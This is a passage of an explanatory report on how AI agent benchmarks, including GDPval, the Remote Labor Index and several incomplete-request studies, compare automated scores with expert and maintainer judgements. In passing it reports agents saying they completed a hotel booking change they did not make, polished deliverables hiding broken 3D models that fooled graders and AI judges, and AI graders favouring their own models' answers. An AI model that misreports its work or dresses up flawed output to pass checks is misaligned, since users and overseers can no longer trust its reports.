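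OpenAI's audits concentrated on problems that models often failed, where they were likely to find scores that were too low. METR's main analysis covered only code that had passed the tests, so the maintainers could lower a score but never raise it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), a study of AI models as code reviewers, warns of a similar bias when researchers recheck only the cases in which a reviewer disagrees with a benchmark's label.

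METR's check of 31 failed attempts suggests that the bias in its results is modest, but the attempts were not a random sample. If maintainers would accept one in ten failed attempts, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18. Errors that cancel out in the score still matter to the person using the code. An agent might lose a point for a good solution to one problem and gain a point for an unusable solution to another, which would leave its score about right but misrepresent what it can do.

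### Newer models and written merge criteria

All five models in METR's March study date from 2024 or 2025. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where it lists its less formal research, included no repeat of the study with newer models.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, is the closest substitute. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 maintainers created its 150 tasks and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. Ordinary tests check some of the requirements, while a language model judges matters such as style. A program also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail.

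In one task, the agent has to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new warning function. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used the new function for the first line of a long message and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later redirected warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

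When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which reproduces Cognition's data. The benchmark changed in between, so the difference does not measure the models' progress.

These percentages are quality scores averaged over attempts, not shares of mergeable code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* confirms that the updated version still gives zero to any attempt that fails a blocker, meaning an essential requirement, so the average cannot exceed the share of attempts that pass them all. Opus 5.5 must therefore have passed every blocker in at least 54.6% of its attempts, and may have failed at least one in up to 45%. That is a respectable result on tasks chosen for their difficulty. But no maintainer reviewed the submissions, and Cognition sells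 its own coding agent.

Another benchmark, *SWE-Gate* (2026), turns the extra demands that reviewers make into separate tests. Many repairs that worked still violated those demands. Both benchmarks make part of the maintainers' judgement reusable, but they fix the criteria in advance, so they can miss unanticipated problems that a maintainer would object to when reading unfamiliar code.

### What this does to time horizons

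In an appendix to its March study, METR calculated time horizons from the tests and then from the maintainers' decisions about the same code:

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
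| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted about two fifths of the code that passed the tests, but four of the five time horizons fell by 80% or more. The formula for the time horizon explains the larger drop. Suppose maintainers merge 58% of the passing code at every task length, which is roughly the corrected rate (39/68). For a 50% chance of a merge, the agent needs an 86% chance of passing the tests. With a β of 0.6, it only reaches 86% on tasks about three doublings shorter than its test-based horizon, so a four-hour horizon would shrink to about half an hour.

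The exact values in the table are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, its completion times are annotators' guesses, and METR mentions no correction for strict reviewers in this calculation. METR is confident only that automatic scoring greatly overstates the horizons on this benchmark for anyone who wants code they can merge.

Dividing every published horizon by six would be a mistake, because METR's main task collection consists largely of self-contained jobs that don't have to fit into a larger project. When the task is to make a trading simulation thirty times faster without changing its results, for example, the scoring program checks most of what the user wants. The discount should be larger for work that other people will have to read, maintain or build on, but we can't determine its size from a study of three Python projects.

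The results also don't show that horizons are growing more slowly than METR reports. If maintainers' review shortened every horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time would stay the same. In METR's data, the doubling time under automatic scoring could be anywhere from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer than under maintainers' review, a range too wide to be useful.

The eight-minute horizon also applies only to first attempts. With one round of comments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have come much closer to its 50-minute horizon. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including the rounds of review. The study would also have to count the maintainers' time, since giving an agent five rounds of comments may take them longer than writing the code themselves.

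## Paid professional work judged by experts

Researchers can compare a maintainer's verdict on code with test results. A floor plan, a sales forecast or an animated advertisement usually has no tests, so someone who knows the trade has to judge it. Two benchmarks from October 2025 rely on such judgements. OpenAI's GDPval consists of office tasks from many professions. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects. In both, people compare an agent's work with a professional's, but GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

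### Tasks written by practitioners

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, taking those with the highest total wages among occupations done mainly on a computer. These include certain jobs in law, nursing administration, engineering and property. They then recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product that the expert made. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to turn a price list into a quote for a customer. At least three reviewers checked every task, and one of them had to confirm that a colleague in the same occupation could complete it with the material supplied.

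The full set contains 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for its main results. The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers corrected mistakes, but nobody timed the work. For the 220 tasks, the paper gives an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in its cost calculations and 9.5 hours in a table of task characteristics. The median is 5 hours and the longest task takes 100 hours, so a few long tasks have a large effect on the average.

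To grade a model, OpenAI gives practitioners from the relevant occupation the request and files, and asks them to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. The "win or tie" rate is the share of verdicts that rated the model's deliverable better than the expert's or equally good. If a task's nine verdicts are four wins, one tie and four losses, the rate is 5/9, or 56%.

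The rate counts ties as well as wins, so 50% does not quite mean that a model is as good as the experts. If graders called every comparison a tie, the rate would be 100%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate at launch, 47.6%, so it lost more often than it won.

Graders also respond to appearance. They particularly liked Opus 4.1's formatting and slide layouts, whereas GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to turn its files into images and check them for visual faults before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

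### What a loss is worth

A deliverable can lose a comparison and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's version. In about 26%, the expert called the work bad and unfit for use, and in about 3% catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. In the remaining ratings, roughly 48%, the expert called it "acceptable but subpar", so the losing work was good enough to use in about 70% of ratings.

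The user still has to find out which deliverables those are. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts, but checking a deliverable took a person 109 minutes. Suppose an expert tries GPT-5 once, checks the result, and does the whole task alone whenever GPT-5's version is not the better one. With a win rate of 39%, that takes 109 minutes of checking plus 61% of the 404 minutes an expert needs for the whole task. Including GPT-5's few minutes, the total is about six hours, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. This estimate understates the speedup for anyone who would use or repair the versions that aren't better, but it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that nobody notices.

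### The same tasks with less context

Graders considered 89% of GDPval's requests well specified by the standards of real work, and 8% underspecified. To see how much this level of detail helps the models, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

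The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates cannot be compared with the main results. It also tested only one model, GPT-5. The shortened requests were still easier than the office manager's message about the export, because much of the missing information was in files that GPT-5 could open. But an agent can only guess at a formatting preference that appears in neither the request nor the files, and if it guesses wrong, it may lose to an expert who knew the preference. Some of the decline may therefore reflect bad luck rather than poor judgement.

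### Buying finished freelance work

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised on Upwork for freelancers who were willing and entitled to sell samples of past projects. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours on the platform and received about $41 per sample. The researchers added some projects that they found online or commissioned, then removed unsuitable ones, which left 240.

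Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The freelancers also reported their hours and the price, which was either what the client had paid or their own estimate of a fair price. Prices are available for 95% of the projects and hours for 84%. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200. GDPval's median task is less than half as long but worth only slightly less, at about $175, which OpenAI calculated from the hours and typical wages.

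Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team, conversation with the client or a long wait for results, and work that evaluators could not view in a web browser. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the benchmark probably understates how much freelance work AI can do. The remaining work is mostly visual or audio, such as animation, 3D models, architecture, games and music. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making five short animations of a pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models.

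### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Three evaluators judge each of the agent's deliverables independently. They read the brief, look at the freelancer's version and then inspect the agent's, taking the view of a reasonable client who ordered the work. They choose one of three ratings:

1. The agent's version satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's or is much lower in quality, so the client would refuse it.
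2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and the client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority verdict is a 2 or a 3. If the freelancer's version has a small flaw, evaluators must forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. They don't use a detailed checklist, because early trials showed that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

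At launch, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, or six projects. These were cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Agents did better at logos, sound effects and interactive charts.

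### Scores since the launch

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives that model 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In October, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. These are 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects, so the top two differ by one project.

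The agents' working conditions improved along with the models. The original computer-use agent had one hour per project by default. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI model that criticised their drafts until it approved them. The usual budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Better conditions must account for some of the increase in scores, though probably not most of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the researchers had already added software and extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

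On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro led in February with a win-or-tie rate of 74%. For newer models, the ranking company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks itself and has an AI model choose between different models' deliverables. In June, the company rated Opus 4.8 at 1890 points and GPT-5.5 at 1769. On the usual scale for such ratings, the judge should prefer Opus 4.8 about two times out of three. Because these comparisons include no human deliverables, the ratings cannot be converted into a win rate against professionals.

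Two OpenAI models have scores on both benchmarks. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page supplies the second figure for GPT-5.2.

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, which may have helped it there. Still, the GDPval score nearly doubled between the two models, while the increase on the Remote Labor Index amounted to only two projects.

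### Why the pictures differ

Length does not seem to be the main obstacle in the freelance projects, although they take about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. On GDPval, models do best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay level or even rise slightly with the freelancer's hours. If length were the main obstacle, models should have done much better on the short projects. The Center concludes that time horizons don't suit this benchmark. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a musician but beyond current models, while some digital art takes a person hours and a model minutes. Even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, too few to establish exactly how success varies with length.

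The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, delivered as text, spreadsheets, slides or PDFs, which models can produce with code. Many freelance projects require the agent to operate design software, watch a video or listen to a recording to check the result. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' Linux computers cannot run popular programs such as Photoshop, so agents must use less capable substitutes.

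Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that the freelance briefs are vaguer than GDPval's requests. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose briefs and files contained everything necessary, and asked freelancers for anything missing. The briefs still leave matters of taste open. One asks for "fun, Halloween-themed" advertisements, so an agent has to know what a paying client would consider fun enough.

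The two benchmarks also judge work by different standards, but this seems a poor explanation for GPT-5's low score on the freelance projects. Graders thought most of its losing GDPval deliverables were usable, so its score might well have been higher if GDPval counted usable work instead of wins. Its failures on the Remote Labor Index must therefore come mainly from the projects. The standard matters more for better models, whose work looks finished.

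### A bathroom design that wins and is refused

Suppose a couple want to renovate a small bathroom. They order pictures of the new design, a floor plan with measurements and a 3D model for their builder. A human designer delivers plain pictures, a correct plan and a usable model. An AI agent delivers beautiful pictures from an image generator and a well-formatted plan, but its 3D model is a few grey blocks. Its pictures also show a shower 120 centimetres wide between walls that are 90 centimetres apart.

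Nine experts compare the two packages. Six prefer the agent's because its pictures are more attractive and its documents are clearer. The other three open the 3D model or check the measurements, and choose the designer's. The agent has a win rate of 67%, but the couple refuse its work because the builder cannot fit the shower.

The comparison counts how many experts prefer the agent's package, but the client needs every essential part to work. If the designer had also got the measurements wrong, graders could still have preferred one package, although the couple would have refused both. The opposite also happens when an agent writes a good report but loses every comparison to an expert's slightly better one.

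Asking evaluators whether work is acceptable is only useful if they look for flaws. In the Remote Labor Index's launch study, evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, far less than GDPval's graders. That was enough to reject an eight-second video, but checking a convincing set of architectural drawings may take much longer.

Something similar to the grey blocks happened in a real freelance project. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen 3D model. Fable 5's work on a jewellery project was less misleading but also fell short. Its engagement ring at first looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but when evaluators examined it, they found that the prongs holding the stone were clumsy.

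### How far graders agree

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie paired with a win or loss as half agreement. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Averaging nearly 2,000 verdicts evens out much of this disagreement in a model's overall score, but a single expert's verdict on a deliverable is not very reliable.

The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but at launch they rejected almost every deliverable. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always on rejections. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can agree on which deliverables are good enough.

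The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. They also checked a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no acceptable work that evaluators had rejected. With a sample this small, the true share of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that scored 2.5% would actually have completed about 8% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators with more time.

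### AI graders

Both teams also built AI graders. OpenAI's grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. It did worse when grading OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI recommends using human graders wherever possible.

The Center for AI Safety found a more serious problem. It built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It then adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, as human evaluators had. On newer models, the same judge was far too generous:

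| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can help compare them. But its percentages show acceptance rising almost sixfold from the older models to Opus 4.8, while the human evaluators' show it rising two and a half times. A judge that cannot operate 3D software properly will miss that an attractive picture has no matching 3D model behind it. Older AI models rarely produced pictures attractive enough for this to matter.

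Using an AI critic during the work may add to the problem. An agent that revises its draft until the critic passes it will correct the faults that AI models can detect and leave the rest. An AI judge that tends to miss similar faults is then likely to approve the result.

### No questions and no second draft

Agents on the Remote Labor Index are allowed to revise their work for an AI critic but not for a client, and their instructions tell them not to ask questions. GDPval also judges a single submission, with no conversation. Both benchmarks may therefore underestimate what an agent could achieve with a little feedback. Similarly, METR's maintainers might have merged more code after a round of comments. In the bathroom example, the couple could have pointed out the narrow wall and asked for a smaller shower.

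The lack of conversation with the client also makes the work easier. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing their projects, and the researchers went back to them for clarifications, so a brief could include details the client had settled only partway through, such as a change of colours or a file format they had forgotten to mention. The agent then doesn't need to discover these requirements, which may have taken the freelancer several messages and a rejected draft. But its first attempt has to match the freelancer's finished version, which may already include the client's corrections.

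## Experiments in which the request is incomplete

The office manager's message about the export omits most of the requirements, unlike the freelancers' briefs. To imitate such a message, researchers delete part of a complete request and test agents on what remains.

An agent given an incomplete request first has to notice that something is missing, such as the name of the accounting program. It may be able to find the answer in files or earlier conversations. Otherwise it has to ask a useful question, such as "Which program do the accountants use?" rather than "What are your requirements?" If nobody is available to answer, it has to choose a sensible default. For example, adding a second export and leaving the old one alone would at least not break the warehouse script.

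### One task in three conditions

The cleanest experiment presents each task in three ways: with the complete request, with details removed, and with details removed but a user available to answer questions. The scoring stays the same. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks in every condition:

| Agent | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
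| A | 80 | 40 | 76 |
| B | 44 | 40 | 43 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 42 |

When details are removed from the requests, the agents look equally good. But B fails at more than half the tasks even when it has all the information, so its main problem is a lack of skill. A and C have the skill, but each loses 40 tasks for lack of information. A recovers 36 of those tasks (90%) by asking for the missing details, while C recovers only 2 (5%). More detailed requests would therefore help someone who uses C, but would hardly help someone who uses B.

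GDPval's shortened requests covered only the first two conditions, so they could not show whether GPT-5 would have asked for what it needed.

### Software problems without the details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used all three conditions on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o replaced each problem description with a vague summary containing, on average, about 18% of the original's words. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full description, the developers' discussion and the files that needed changing, and was instructed to say it didn't have the information if a question went beyond these. In the third condition, the agent had to ask questions and could consult the user up to three times.

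All six models did better when they could ask questions, but none did as well as with the complete description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. These percentages are shares of the full score rather than of the loss recovered, so they can make asking look more effective than it was. Agent C in the example would get 53% despite recovering almost nothing.

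In this experiment, the instructions told the agents that details were missing. To test whether agents notice missing details themselves, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either the full description or the summary and let them decide whether to ask. When the instructions said to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases where it had only the summary, and asked needlessly in 8% of the cases where it had the full description. With instructions that stressed how much success depended on asking, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1 asked nearly every time once encouraged, including in 95% of the cases where it had the full description.

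The requests in this test were easy to recognise as incomplete because the summaries looked nothing like normal descriptions. A long, precise request with one crucial line missing would be harder to recognise.

The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about things it couldn't find there, such as which function failed. It got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that someone reporting a bug probably wouldn't know. Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user didn't know.

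A good answer helps only if the agent uses it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% of the problems where it had learned from the user which files to change, compared with 38% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with this information than without it, often because it searched the code again for files the user had just named. The agents chose when to ask, so differences between the problems may explain part of both results. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a later study of software tasks, measures how much each type of missing information affects success and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

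Leading models remember parts of SWE-bench Verified, so they may also fill in missing parts of a request from memory. In one problem about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder cited internet standards from memory and correctly guessed what the missing text required. It may have used sound professional knowledge or remembered the actual solution, but neither would include something like an office manager's preferences.

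### Later models and other missing details

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI repeated the comparison with models from late 2025. They removed one or two details from tasks in three benchmarks. The clearest comparison comes from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents choose and use software tools. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts. The last column is calculated from the other three columns.

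| Model | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, user available | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% |

The scores in the first column are perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three models could complete. Their selection also affected the second column. They ran agents on many incomplete requests, then chose 50 that had always led to failure, 30 with mixed results and 20 for which the agents had reliably guessed what was missing. The drop to about 45% therefore doesn't show how much an ordinary vague request lowers scores. The last column is more informative. Even with a user who knew the answer, the models recovered only about half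 to two thirds of what they had lost.

When no user was available, every model did worse with two details missing than with one. With a user available, four of the five models did better when two were missing, possibly because a single missing detail is easier to overlook. The groups were small and contained different tasks, so this could be chance.

On SWE-bench Pro problems with details removed, GPT-5.2 overtook Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models could ask a user questions. Without that option, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the problems and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. With it, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose to 91%.

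How often a model asks varies between experiments, however. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that on office tasks in a simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had earlier found rates of 87%, 79% and 32% on tasks from the same simulated company. Differences in the instructions may explain much of this gap. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask in the later experiment, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, and could already have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

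### Goals, context and rules

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the effects of different gaps in the request. They took 48 tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the rules were either vague or missing. In one task, the complete request is for a precise count of the lines in a file. The vague version is a request for a suitable summary, and the version without a goal only names the file. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

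Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version.

| Request | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
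| Vague context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague rules | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing rules | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are optimistic because they assume one question brings out everything the agent needs. They still suggest that a missing goal would do less damage than a vague one if someone were there to answer the agent's questions. Agents ask more often when the goal is missing, whereas a phrase like "suitable summary" lets them carry on with whatever they think is suitable. Pu and colleagues likewise noticed that expressions such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

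Agents scored zero when the request omitted a rule. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with complete requests, but each time they broke the missing rule, such as a ban on using certain protected information. Agents should sometimes recognize a limit without being told, just as a careful new employee would not open a file of passwords merely because it was accessible. But nobody can follow an arbitrary rule without having heard of it, and a test that no run passes cannot distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Agents rarely ask whether they are allowed to do something, so users should state prohibitions even if they leave other things vague.

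Results on complete requests were a poor guide to results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when they had all the information, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when they didn't. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with an average of 24.8% across the six incomplete versions, compared with 17.0% for Sol. The order stayed the same in the estimates with answers. How often agents asked a question also depended on the harness. With the same models, they asked one in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

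### Preferences from earlier conversations

Removing a line from a request tests whether an agent can cope with one gap. A personal assistant also needs to remember what its user wanted in earlier sessions. *π-Bench* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, and the two share a set of files throughout.

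In one session, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan at 20 to 30 yuan. They don't mention that they also want the plan to suit their weight and fitness goals, list the protein, fat and carbohydrates in every meal, use a table and include fallback meals. The agent could work out much of this from earlier sessions.

The benchmark has 524 of these unstated requirements, called hidden intents. Annotators wrote them by starting from the work routines of people in each field and deciding what the opening request would leave out. A hidden intent must affect the result and be specific enough to check. The agent must also be able to discover it from earlier sessions, from files or by asking.

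GPT-5.4 plays the users and tracks the hidden intents. After each reply from the agent, it first checks whether the agent has already satisfied any of them, then whether the agent has asked specifically about one. A general question such as "anything else?" doesn't count. If the agent has done neither, GPT-5.4 reveals one of the remaining intents. The session continues until the agent has satisfied, asked about or been told every hidden intent.

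The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents that the agent met or asked about before the user had to mention them. If a task has five hidden intents and the user has to mention two, the agent scores 60%. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the agent has fulfilled by the end of the task. A program checks exact requirements, such as whether an order contains the right product, and GPT-5.4 judges the rest.

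| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 did reasonable work once it knew the requirements, but left most of them for the user to bring up. Seed2.0 Pro discovered more of the requirements but used them less well. The gap between completeness and proactivity was largest in administrative legal work, such as handing a case over to a colleague, where the nine models tested averaged 84% for completeness but only 38% for proactivity. They could draft the documents but often didn't mention missing papers or the next steps.

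To measure the value of earlier sessions, the researchers removed them and repeated the last task in each group of related tasks. Proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9% for GPT-5.4, and by an average of 9.5 points across three models. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points because the user eventually supplied whatever the agent had failed to discover, so the history mainly saved the user from explaining things again.

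Agents met far more hidden intents by acting than by asking. GPT-5.4 met 57% without asking and 12% by asking, and no model met more than 12.3% by asking. The score credits both equally, which is reasonable as long as the agent guesses right, but it doesn't penalize unwanted additions. An agent that puts everything in a table and adds fallback plans to every answer will satisfy some hidden intents by luck, and may annoy a real user.

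GPT-5.4 judged the agents and also came first for proactivity, which could have biased the results. But three experts who checked 120 sessions disagreed with only 1.5% of its decisions about hidden intents and 2.7% of those about the checklist, so the judging is unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

### Whether the agent did what it said

An agent can ask the right question, get the answer and still not do the job. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking number, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

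ThinkingBox-Bench contains 507 such tasks from five fictional businesses. A simulated user has private information, such as the booking number and the wish to be away from the lifts, and reveals it only when the agent asks. A program then compares the records with those a correct solution would leave. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right explanation. The agent may reach that result in any way. A language model judges only points that could be worded in many ways, such as whether the agent warned the guest that the hotel could not guarantee a quiet room.

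GPT-5.4 did best of the 12 models, with a success rate of 65% over 20 attempts per task. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but every time on only 25%. Microsoft traced 77.5% of failed runs to problems with tools, such as an error or unsuccessful search that the agent didn't recover from. In another 12.1%, the agent changed the records incorrectly.

Most of these failures seem to come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of information, but this is an interpretation of the logs, since the benchmark has no version with complete requests. The missing information is also easy to identify. An agent that needs a booking number to open a reservation will almost certainly notice that it doesn't have one, whereas the export program would let an agent use the wrong decimal mark.

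### When the user is also a model

In all these experiments with a user who replies, a language model plays the user, so researchers can run thousands of conversations under the same conditions. But the model answers from a description of what the user wants, and real people may behave differently.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and complained less when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agents higher than people did.

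In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the customer's role in τ-bench's shopping tasks. Compared with these participants, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A benchmark with simulated users could therefore hide that an agent serves some groups of customers less well.

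Simulated users may be less helpful than people when they don't know the answer to a question. When a question goes beyond its notes, the user in *Ambig-SWE* can only say it doesn't have the information. A real office manager who didn't know which file format the accountants needed could ring them and ask.

Comparing simulated users with people on fixed tasks does not address a harder problem, which is that real users often discover what they want only when they see a draft. The people in these comparisons receive a goal along with the task. The office manager might open the first export, notice that it lists every instalment separately and realise that the accountants need one total per customer. Asking questions at the start would not have revealed this, because the office manager had never thought about it. Even in *π-Bench*, where requirements come up gradually, somebody wrote them all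 down before the first message.

Showing such users a rough draft may be a better way to find out what they want than asking them a list of questions. To test this, researchers would need real users who bring their own work, see a first version, change their minds and judge the final one. Such a study would be slow and hard to repeat, but it would come closer to measuring whether agents can work out what users want.

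### How many questions would a person need?

None of the main experiments tests people on the same incomplete requests. Choosing the people would be hard, because a contractor who has never met the office manager might need to ask ten questions where an assistant who has worked there for years might need none. The maintainers who fixed METR's code in a fraction of the contractors' time had a similar advantage.

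A human baseline would therefore need at least two groups, one of newcomers and one of people who know the client. Both should have access to the same files as the agent, and researchers should record the participants' questions as well as their results. Researchers would compare an agent without any history with the newcomers. For an agent that has had 20 sessions with the same user, the people who know the client are the fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 lost 13.6 points without the earlier sessions, which gives an idea of how much familiarity helps an agent, but nobody knows how much a person would lose.

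Whether an agent's questions should count against its autonomy depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. Each answer it receives counts as an intervention, but an evaluation that treats every question as a failure rewards guessing. In the *AM-Bench* experiment, an agent that sensibly stops to ask what to do with a file scores zero, as does one that produces the wrong report.

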